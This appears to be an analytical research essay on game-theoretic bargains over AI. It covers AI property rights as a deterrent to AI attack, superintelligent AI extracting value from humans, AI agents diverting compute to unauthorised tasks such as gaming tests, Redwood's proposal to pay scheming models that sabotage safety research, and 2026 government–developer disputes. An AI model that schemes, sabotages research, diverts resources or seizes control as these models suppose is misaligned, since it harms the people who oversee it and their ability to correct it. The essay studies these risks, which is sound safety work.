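Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce a small exchange, such as an hour of computing time for help with a vaccine. In their example each such trade is worth 3 to both sides, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force. The choice then looks like this:

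| | Humans trade | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI trades** | more than 5,000 each | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 | 1,000 each |

This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only of very patient parties. An endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. That is less than 5,000 unless

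**δ ≥ 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994.**

Below that, no number of trades is enough. But the patience a party needs over a year depends heavily on how often it trades. With one trade a week, it needs a yearly discount factor of 0.97, with one a day 0.80, and with ten a day only 0.11. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, which would make even an impatient party prefer trade. The choice depends on how much trade is worth in a year compared with what a party could seize at once.

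Their model also assumes that an attacker forfeits everything it earned from earlier trades. In their appendix's three-round version, each trade earns 4 and an attack brings the attacker's total to 10, less than the 12 from three trades. But an AI that had saved the 8 from its first two trades, and kept it after attacking, would end up with 18. If it knew which round was last, it would attack in that round, and humans who foresaw this would attack earlier. Trade therefore prevents an attack only while both sides expect much more trade to come, however much they have already gained.

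Trust matters too, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Let V be the value of all future trade to each side. A party should trade only if the chance that the other side will also trade is at least

1,000 / (V − 4,000).

A party has to be almost certain when V has only just passed 5,000, but a 50% chance is enough at 6,000 and a 10% chance is enough at 14,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Humans could still gain from exploiting weak systems at little risk, so giving up that gain to trade with them would be a believable sign of what humans intend to do later.

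There is evidence that trade promotes peace among people. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. But in these cases, neither side could expect to do without the other permanently.

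An AI that is better than people at everything might still need them, because its time is valuable. Suppose looking after its own servers would take an hour in which the AI could otherwise make 100 units of progress towards its goal. If people will do the job for something worth 10 units to the AI, it gains 90 by hiring them. If it becomes ten times as productive and they still accept 10, it gains 990. But if those people also use energy that the AI could turn into 1,100 units, it does better without them.

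Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails for the most capable systems. An AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing, and had no use for human work, would have no reason to trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to happen, whereas Mohseni argues that the gains from trade can disappear once an AI no longer depends on people. In the meantime, rights would at least give the AI something to lose. A court could fine an AI that owned property, and the law could make its rights conditional on not building up the means to attack.

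### When the AI is far stronger

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what might restrain a superintelligent AI that does not care about people but wants what they produce. Thompson considers four cases, in which humans are progressively weaker.

In the first, governments can still punish theft. The threat is believable only if they would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Otherwise the AI can steal safely, and many thefts, each too small to be worth punishing, could add up to a large loss.

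In the second case no government can punish the AI, but people can move to territory that a rival AI controls. Let S be what the AI gets in a year by taking everything, T what it gets by taking little enough that people stay, and s what it gets each year after they leave. It holds back if

**δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).**

This is the test from the running example, with S, T and s in place of 100, 50 and 30. The threat to leave depends on the rivals competing, since people have nowhere better to go if every AI takes as much as it can.

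In the third case, there is one dominant AI and people cannot escape it. It has the same reason for restraint as Olson's bandit who stays, since people who lose everything stop producing more than they need to survive. The condition is the same, with T now standing for a tax. Suppose people would produce 100 a year untaxed, and their output falls in proportion to the tax rate. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50%, at which people produce 50 and keep 25. If seizing the whole 50 would reduce its later takings to 5 a year, it keeps to the tax at any δ above 25/45, or 0.56. People survive, but on a quarter of what they could have had and with no say in the arrangement. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery.

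In the fourth case the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays first. Thompson takes this from Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Once the AI has paid, the goods it might have stolen are already owed to it. It pays in advance if β, its discount factor over the wait for delivery, is at least I/E, where E is the value of the goods to it and I is what it could get by ignoring people and doing something else. If E is 100 and I is 60, β must be at least 0.6. The arrangement requires that people be free to refuse to work, and an AI strong enough to enslave them might not leave them that choice.

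Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is short-sighted. Safety also requires that human output stay valuable to the AI. If machines could replace that output, s would be as high as T, and no amount of patience would make the AI hold back. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it does as a side effect, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

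Saklakov finds that patience makes an AI more likely to take over, whereas Thompson finds that it protects people. The models differ in what follows a breach. Thompson's AI loses income every year because people produce less, while Saklakov's takes a one-time loss and then never risks shutdown again. A developer who could set its AI's patience would therefore want it high if the AI would still need human work after seizing power, and low if it wouldn't.

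Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software doesn't age and can have backups. That may be true of an AI that nobody can switch off. But developers retire today's models within a few years, and an AI that expects to be retired has a much shorter future to protect, unless it cares about what happens afterwards.

### When an agent diverts resources at work

Less powerful AI agents can also take a share of what they manage without anyone's agreement. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. Its objective includes both the firm's profit and a score from the unauthorised task, which the owner doesn't value. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

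Market prices somewhat discourage the agents from diverting capacity. If they all divert it, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. The remaining useful capacity is scarcer and labour is cheaper, so each unit of that capacity adds more to profit. An agent that cares about profit at all then has more reason to do useful work.

But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, as when an agent's actions damage systems that others rely on. The disaster destroys profits and leaves the agents' scores untouched. Let m be the share of profit that firms can expect to keep, a the useful capacity and b the diverted capacity. The agent diverts capacity until

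m × (profit from one more unit of a) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The right-hand side is the score from diverting one more unit. The weight ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the score's appeal fades. Scarcity raises the profit from useful work, and the risk of disaster lowers m.

In one of Pinter's examples these forces balance at three levels of diversion. The other columns come from putting those levels into Pinter's formulas.

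| Capacity diverted | Profit from one more useful unit (no diversion = 1) | Chance of disaster | Profit firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.02 | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 1.4 | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 5.1 | 99% | 2% |

The middle level is unstable, so a small change in what agents expect would move them away from it. At the highest level, useful work is five times as valuable as with no diversion, but disaster is almost certain, so agents have little reason to protect the profits. If there were no risk of disaster, they would divert only about 1.4% of capacity. Identical agents can therefore behave well or badly depending on what they expect others to do.

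A misaligned agent may also do no harm. In this example, if ψ is below about 0.017, the only equilibrium is for agents to divert nothing. Between there and 0.020, they may still divert nothing, but they may also divert a great deal if each expects the others to. Above about 0.027, they divert heavily in every equilibrium. An overseer who saw no diversion could not tell whether ψ was far below the range where heavy diversion is possible or already in it.

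Checking the agents helps less than a single firm might expect. When all firms check more, useful work increases and raises wages, which makes diversion a little more attractive again. Pinter finds that moving some spending from new capacity to checks can still leave people better off.

Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied a single equilibrium with little diversion, but their pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses. These answers are weak evidence, especially since they come from the kind of system under study. Pinter's model also assumes that agents care about profit. Prices would not restrain an agent that cared only about its score.

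Shared risk is dangerous because the agent's reward survives the disaster. If the disaster reduced the reward as much as it reduced profits, this danger would disappear. Anyone designing a payment for an AI could likewise make the payment worthless if things go badly for humans.

### Paying an AI to reveal that it is misaligned

Redwood Research proposes a payment of roughly this kind for what it calls "early schemers". These are misaligned AI systems that act strategically but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system might quietly sabotage safety research so that a later AI might take over and further its goals. Redwood would offer it something better in return for demonstrating its misalignment, reporting security flaws and stopping the sabotage.

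An early AI may gain little by refusing a deal, because it benefits only if a later AI takes over and that AI shares its goals or chooses to reward it. Suppose the later AI has a 30% chance of taking over if the early AI commits sabotage, and a 15% chance if the early AI helps humans instead. Suppose also that a later AI that took over would have a 5% chance of serving the early AI's goals. Refusing the deal then gives the early AI an expected 1.5% of the future. Accepting gives it 0.75% from the remaining chance of a takeover, plus whatever humans give it if they stay in control.

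If the AI thinks humans have an even chance of keeping their promise, it needs an offer of only about 1.8% of the future. If it puts that chance at 10%, it needs 8.8%. Humans would gain from giving up any share up to about 17.6%, so a deal is possible as long as the AI thinks there is at least a 5% chance that they will keep their promise. An AI with modest wants would accept much less. A larger offer can make up for doubt, but Redwood cautions that an overly generous one may be hard to believe.

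Redwood sees establishing this credibility as the main obstacle. The AI takes the greater risk by negotiating, because it may reveal what it is and then forget the conversation, while the developer remembers it. Developers also sometimes train models on invented facts, which gives the AI reason to doubt a document describing a generous deal. And because an AI is not a legal person, it cannot take a developer to court.

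The developer's reputation could give it a reason to keep its side of the deal. Suppose each generation of models provides help worth 15 and the developer owes it 10 in return. By breaking the deal, the developer saves 10 once but loses the 5 it would have gained from each later generation. It therefore keeps the deal if its discount factor from one generation to the next is at least 10/15, or about 0.67. But later models have to learn of the breach, and the developer chooses what they read. The incentive also disappears when the developer expects to need no further deals.

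Redwood would therefore give the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests but may not do anything illegal or dangerous. The AI then has to trust the trustees more than the developer. Redwood admits that existing law may not bind the trustees firmly, so the arrangement depends heavily on choosing people who believe in the task.

The timing of payment depends on what the developer can check. It can test a reported security flaw and pay at once, which would also build a record of keeping its word. It can't yet tell whether a model has stopped sabotaging research. Redwood would hold most of the money until there are better tools for checking this and society is stable. The delay also guards against false claims of scheming, because the developer would pay for real help rather than for a confession.

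An AI that discounts heavily would find a deal less attractive if the reward came after a long delay. But the reward from a successor's takeover is also distant, so discounting lowers the value of both rewards and may not change which the AI prefers. An AI that wants something soon, such as computing time for its own project, has little reason to scheme on behalf of a successor, and might accept a deal that offers a small immediate reward.

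Deferring payment also gives a patient AI a reason to keep even those parts of the deal that nobody can check yet, because it collects only if humans are still in control when the payment falls due. This reason is only as strong as the AI's belief that the trustees will pay.

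## Writing terms for a future the parties forecast differently

The value of a deferred payment depends on the state of the world when it falls due, and well-informed people disagree about what that state will be. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published in November 2026, gives new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecasters all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at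 around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The two differ mainly over whether better AI systems can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power is fixed. Time will settle the question, but an agreement signed today has to suit people on both sides of it. (The figures in the examples below are invented, except where they come from a named source.)

### Why both sides gain from a bet

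Parties who disagree about the future can both prefer terms that depend on what happens, because each expects the events in which those terms favour it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works this out for an AI system that serves two principals with different beliefs.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

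A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities cannot carry out this policy. If the weights are roughly equal it halves the cake, and if they are very unequal it favours the same person whatever colour it sees. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. The paper proves that such a policy must, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, always choose the action that maximises

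**w₁P₁(o)·E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)·E₂[U₂].**

Here o is everything the system has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under principal 1's beliefs, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect. The system therefore calculates each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs. It gives more weight to whichever principal predicted the observations better, so the relative weights never change if the principals have the same beliefs.

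Some of the gain from the bet is illusory, because Alice and Bob cannot both have a 90% chance of getting the cake. The bet always produces a total utility of 30, whereas halving the cake produces 40. Critch's result also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. A government that suspects a developer has seen better evidence should ask for that evidence before it bets. Critch also leaves two problems open. Principals may gain by misstating their beliefs, and a Pareto optimal policy may give one of them less than its fallback.

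### When the loser would rather leave

Suppose A and B own an AI system equally, and each year brings either fast or slow growth. A puts the chance of a fast year at 80%, and B puts it at 20%. Both have logarithmic utility (η = 1), so Critch's rule divides the income in proportion to their weights. One fast year moves the shares from 50–50 to 80–20, because A thought a fast year four times as likely as B did. If neither changes its forecast, a second fast year moves them to 94–6.

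Now add the payoffs of the running example, with δ = 0.8. With logarithmic utility, a party keeps the agreement for a fixed share x if

ln x ≥ 0.2 ln 100 + 0.8 ln 30, which means **x ≥ 38.**

If A and B bet on a single year and then leave the shares at 80–20, B breaks the agreement as soon as it loses the bet.

If they bet again every year, B has a reason to wait, because it forecasts that the next year will probably be slow and will move the shares back. Counting all the later bets, B's position at 80–20 is worth as much to it as a steady share of 46. At 94–6 it is worth only a steady 24, so B would leave after a second fast year, just as A would leave after two slow ones. But once both foresee these exits, B's position at 80–20 is worth only a steady 33, so B would leave after one fast year, and A would likewise leave after one slow year. The agreement would then end next year whether it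 is fast or slow, so neither side has a reason to keep it this year. Two owners who followed Critch's rule exactly would therefore need an outside enforcer.

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which people can insure each other against bad years but cannot commit to paying. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that people who are patient enough end up sharing their risks fully in the long run, while less patient people never do, even under the best agreement they can sustain. The remedy in this theory is to change the shares only as much as needed to keep each side in the agreement.

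A and B therefore follow Critch's rule, but stop shifting the shares at the point where going further would make the losing party leave. In the example, that limit is about 89–11. One fast year moves the shares to 80–20, a second moves them to 89–11 instead of 94–6, and a slow year starts to move them back. Because neither party ever gains by leaving, the agreement no longer unravels backward from its later years.

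B accepts 11 only because it is still 80% sure that the next year will be slow. After two fast years in a row it might well lose that confidence and want to leave. A limit of 62–38 is safer, since B would stay for 38 even if it expected never to win another bet. This limit makes the deal only modestly less valuable. With a single bet, each side values the deal, on its own forecast, at a steady 56, compared with 61 for an 80–20 bet if the loser could be trusted to honor it, and 50 for an equal split with no bet.

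Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than A and B do. Two equal owners who put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 50% and 20% would move to a 71–29 split if it happened and a 38–62 split if it did not. With the payoffs of the running example, the 38–62 split would just hold but the 71–29 split would not, so the contract would need a limit that applies if the explosion happens.

### Signing before anyone knows who will win

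Parties can gain from terms that depend on events even when they agree about the odds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes several such deals. In one, Annie and Bob each own half of a total that is equally likely to turn out to be 200 or 20. Annie values every unit equally, and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 if the total is large, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's expected amount rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his uncertain share rises from 31.6 to 35.5. A company with an η close to 0 could insure a government in this way.

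The most ambitious deal Forethought describes is between two great powers that each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will have 1. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so an agreement to take 5,000 each gives both sides fifty times that amount. The gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. In the table, the gain is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives just enough to prefer a deal to the race.

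| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9% |

Forethought concludes that the two sides should sign as early as possible. If both are rational and share the same information, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. A shift toward certainty reduces the gain from a deal by more than an equal shift toward uncertainty increases it, so waiting shrinks the gain on average. The side that is behind has more reason to hurry and can offer the other side better terms for signing now.

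This argument assumes the two sides agree about the odds. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each would settle for about 1,600 units, so both would accept an equal split. If each is 95% sure of winning, each insists on more than 6,300, and no division of the 10,000 units will satisfy both. Both will accept an equal split as long as neither puts its own chance above about 92%.

The agreement is harder to keep than to sign, because a side that becomes able to take everything could have 10,000 units instead of 5,000. The second 5,000 is worth little to a party with logarithmic utility, so it would keep the agreement if trying to seize everything carried at least a 7.5% chance of leaving it with 1 unit. A party with linear utility (η = 0) would keep the agreement only if that chance were about 50%, and it would have had no reason to sign. The value of η therefore matters at least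 as much for keeping the agreement as it did for growth.

Forethought suggests that the powers could preserve that danger by growing in proportion to each other, so that neither could win with a single breach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept each side vulnerable to the other by limiting defences. Such an arrangement works only as well as each side can see the other's capabilities, and Forethought concedes that a country might build the decisive technology in secret.

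People may also sign away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth. Forethought proposes capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10%. It also suggests letting a future AI model, agreed on by the parties, void a deal that was a mistake given what they could have known when they signed. That clause would need careful drafting, because every party that loses a bet will want to call the deal a mistake.

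### Other ways to write the terms

Instalments limit how much either side can take at once. Suppose A pays B 100 to accept limits on its AI system that cost B 60. If A pays everything in advance, B can keep the money and ignore the limits. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, B receives 10 and bears a cost of 6 at each step. Cheating at one step saves B 6 but loses it the net gain of 4 from every later step. As long as no step is known to be the last, B complies if its discount factor from one step to the next is at least 0.6.

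Instalments help less when a party simply owes money, for example after losing a bet. If leaving the agreement would cost B 20 a year starting next year, that loss is worth 80 today at δ = 0.8. B will therefore pay at most 80 in present value, whether in one sum or over many years.

Paying later can also make a deal safer. In the running example, with η = 0 and δ = 0.8, B will stay for a steady 44 a year, or for 20 in the first year and 50 in every later year. Both cost A the same in present value. The steady payments are always only just enough to keep B. The rising ones give B 6 more than it needs from the second year on, so a small shock then no longer breaks the agreement. Debraj Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2002) proves a general result of this kind for a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who may renege on it. Efficient sequences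 of agreements eventually give the agent the best terms that any self-enforcing sequence can.

Late payment requires B to believe that A will still want to pay. B shouldn't believe this if A is gaining power, and B gains little from the promise if it discounts heavily or expects the world to be unrecognisable by then. A payment due in 2035 may seem nearly worthless to someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast, but not to someone who shares Erdil's.

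Collateral works even for impatient parties, because they lose it as soon as they break the agreement. At δ = 0.8, the party with the smaller share of a 60–40 split comes out 20 ahead by breaking the agreement. If that party deposits 20 and forfeits it on a breach, the split just holds. But the deposit has to grow with the stakes. If the system's yearly income grew tenfold and stayed there, the party would need a deposit of 200. Forethought points out that escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody has yet, which is a serious limitation when most of the value lies in the future. A deposit of chips or shares in AI companies might rise in value with the stakes, though rival states would still need someone they both trusted to hold it.

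Review dates let the parties sign without settling everything. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible. But it objects to agreements that expire on a fixed date, because whichever side is stronger then will dictate the new terms, so both may race for a better position as the date approaches.

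How much a party gains by improving its fallback before a review depends on what happens if the review fails. Suppose the agreement then lapses and the parties split an income of 100 a year by Nash's rule. If A raises its own fallback from 30 to 50 before the review and cuts B's from 30 to 10, its share rises from 50 to 70, which is a strong reason to race. If the old terms instead continue until both sides agree on new ones, a better fallback helps A only if it can credibly threaten to leave. The parties to a pause on AI development may not be able to continue the old terms, since monitoring the pause can eventually cost more than the pause is worth.

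With automatic triggers, the parties avoid a new negotiation by agreeing in advance what will change and when. This suits a field in which opinions shift quickly. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI would by then be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now infer from METR's findings that it is doing so. The parties would have reopened a contract tied to forecasts within the quarter, but a contract tied to measured progress could have moved to its next stage without new talks.

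It is hard to find something to measure that both sides can see. The acceleration of research inside a company would be the most relevant measure, but Anthropic redacted the key evidence about its own acceleration. Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators have access only at each company's discretion, although Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. A trigger that relied on such access would depend on the cooperation of the party it was meant to bind. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this measure could help developers pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so it falls as models improve. It is simple to compute, but outsiders would still need to know that a company had reported its best model.

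Measurement errors weaken a trigger without making it useless. Suppose that A and B tie their shares to a report of fast or slow growth that is wrong 10% of the time. A then puts the probability of a fast-growth report at 0.74 and B puts it at 0.26, so one such report moves the shares to 74–26 instead of 80–20. Deliberate errors are worse. A developer that gains a larger share from fast growth has a reason to exaggerate it, and one that would face tighter limits under fast growth has a reason to hide it.

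Third parties can enforce some of these terms. Two companies can go to court, but Forethought doubts that common-law courts would enforce a promise of income from a contract that does not exist yet. Private parties might instead appoint an AI model as arbiter. They would agree now on the developer, the wording of the question and the fairness tests the model must pass. They would then put the question to the model on a set date.

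For states, Forethought considers AI systems that would retaliate automatically against a breach or hold their own side to the terms, and a jointly built, AI-run force strong enough to deter either power. In the past, both sides would have tried to capture any such enforcer first. Forethought argues that an AI enforcer's motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, and is more hopeful than not that some mix of methods would work. That hope depends on alignment and verification methods that do not exist yet. If they failed, the powers would have given control to something neither could overrule, which is worse than most of the breaches it was meant to prevent.

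### When commitments clash

Devices that make promises believable also make demands believable. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents that can bind themselves to a way of bargaining before they meet. If one has locked in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other a demand for 70%, they cannot agree, and each takes its outside option, which may be conflict. Early commitment may protect humans from an AI that is gaining power, but it can cause a disaster if both sides commit separately.

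Greater intelligence need not prevent this. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. Two reasonable negotiators can hold different ideas of a fair division, such as the largest total or the most equal shares, and can refuse anything less to avoid being exploited. Choosing between these ideas of fairness is itself a bargaining problem, because each one favours someone. The negotiators can also start from different beliefs, so that one takes the other's serious threat for a bluff.

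Torges' evidence comes from people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers by university students in Western countries usually fell between 42% and 48%, while in fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems that companies train separately might likewise learn incompatible standards, so Torges wants developers to coordinate before they deploy such systems. Like the powers in Forethought's example, the developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to argue about.

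If the parties can't agree on one standard, they can still agree on what to do when their standards conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that can read each other's code. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

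Each owner can add a renegotiation step to its assistant's program. The program first works out what would happen if both assistants followed their original instructions. If both programs name the same alternative that is better for at least one owner and worse for neither, they choose it. Otherwise they follow their original instructions. Here both could name slot 3, which would raise each owner's payoff from 0 to 1. The paper calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves nobody worse off whatever the original instructions were.

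Showing a willingness to renegotiate need not weaken an owner's position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to a certain point. That point gives each player the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. The main assumption is that the other side will not punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate.

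In the running example, with δ = 0.8 and η = 0, the splits that last run from 44–56 to 56–44. If A and B each commit to demanding 56, their demands add up to 112, and both fall back to 30, which wastes 40 a year. If they have agreed to renegotiate to the worst that either could get from an efficient split that lasts, each gets 44 and they waste only 12 a year.

The safeguard may also make clashes more common. A party gets 44 whether it gives in to a demand for 56 or holds out and renegotiates, so it no longer gains anything by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may do no better than the guaranteed minimum even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. The safeguard limits the damage from a clash, but the parties still have to find a split that uses the whole 100.

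The order of commitments also matters. DiGiovanni describes agents that make a partial commitment early and settle their demands later, once they know more. Parties to a compromise over control could likewise agree on how to renegotiate before they bind themselves to any particular share. They would not need to read each other's code to do this. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that countries might write climate laws whose terms depend on the laws other countries pass, and governments could draft AI laws in the same way.

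## Applying the tests to actual bargains over AI

This section applies the tests to four bargains from 2025 and 2026. The questions are the same for each: who controls what, what each side could gain by breaking the deal, what it would fall back on if the deal failed, how long it expects to remain a party, how growth changes the stakes, who is gaining power, how anyone would notice a breach, and how the terms can change.

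A few cases chosen by hand illustrate the models and do not confirm them. Three of these four made news because the parties fell out or had to rewrite their terms, while bargains that hold quietly get little coverage. With this many tests available, at least one will also fit almost any outcome after the event, so each case below comes with a rival explanation. (The figures in the worked examples are invented.)

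### The US government and the release of new models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order providing for a "voluntary framework" on frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing requirement, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

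Export controls gave the government another way to stop a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models the same day (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

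OpenAI gave way before any such letter arrived. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default but thought it was the best route to wider access.

In this bargain, developers decide what to build and when to offer it, and the government can take a finished model off the market. Developers are tempted to release without waiting, but a release is public, and the government can respond within a day. The test that best explains OpenAI's caution is therefore whether a breach would be noticed and answered in time.

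The threat has to be large enough as well as quick. A developer that skips a 30-day review gains 30 days of sales. With constant daily sales, a ban deters the developer only if it expects the ban to last more than 30 days. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, which would not have been enough. But nobody knew on June 12 how long the ban would last, and a developer deciding whether to defy the government has to allow for a much longer one. Growth hardly affects this comparison, because it raises the value of both the days gained and the days lost.

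A ban also deters developers from skipping the review only if cooperating makes a ban much less likely. Suppose a developer gains 30 days by skipping the review but then has an 80% chance of a 60-day ban, so it expects to lose 48 days. If cooperative developers are never banned, it does better by cooperating. But if they face a 40% chance of the same ban, they expect to lose 24 days anyway. Skipping the review then adds only 24 days to the expected loss, which is less than the 30 days gained, so the developer skips it.

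The government has done little to make cooperation look safe. The Center for American Progress reported that the administration did not finish the framework until August and then kept the text secret. Anthropic had therefore broken no agreement in June. An official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter before it went out and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the restrictions. Other developers could therefore learn little from the episode about how to avoid a ban.

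Since then, only the companies have taken on new commitments. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the option of turning these steps into law later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of the four commitments limits when the government may step in.

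It is harder to say who is gaining power. More capable models give the government more reason to intervene, but they make it more dependent on the few companies that can build them. The companies will probably outlast this administration, though the next one would inherit the same export controls.

The rival explanation, suggested in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, is that officials were not seriously alarmed by the models and wanted to hurt Anthropic, which had quarrelled with them over military use. OpenAI had no such quarrel and still had to limit its release, which Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took as a sign of a general policy. But the government pulled Anthropic's models after release and approached OpenAI before release, which could mean either that it treated Anthropic more harshly or that it had learned from its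 first attempt.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI used to depend partly on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the contract defined it. This automatic trigger was a poor one because OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, also knew most about whether it had been met. Ticong (2025) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that in October 2025 the two companies extended Microsoft's rights to the technology and added independent verification of any claim to have reached AGI.

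On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026), who compared the two statements, read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The percentage OpenAI pays stays the same, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

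The analysis of terms that depend on forecasts fits this case best, but it raises a puzzle. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft 10 at the end of each of the next five years, but the payments stop for good once OpenAI reaches AGI. If both companies put the chance of that at 20% a year, the payments are worth about 27 on average (ignoring discounting). A fixed total of 27 would cost neither side anything on average and would spare both the uncertainty.

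Now suppose OpenAI still thinks the chance is 20% a year, but Microsoft thinks it is 5%. OpenAI expects to pay 27 and Microsoft expects to receive 43, so no fixed total looks good to both. They should keep the clause, for the same reason that Alice and Bob in Critch's example prefer to bet on the colour of the cake. The company building the technology would naturally be the more optimistic one. They dropped the clause anyway, which suggests either that their forecasts were closer than this or that they would have paid a good deal to avoid arguing over whether a particular system counted. Microsoft's side did stress certainty when explaining the deal.

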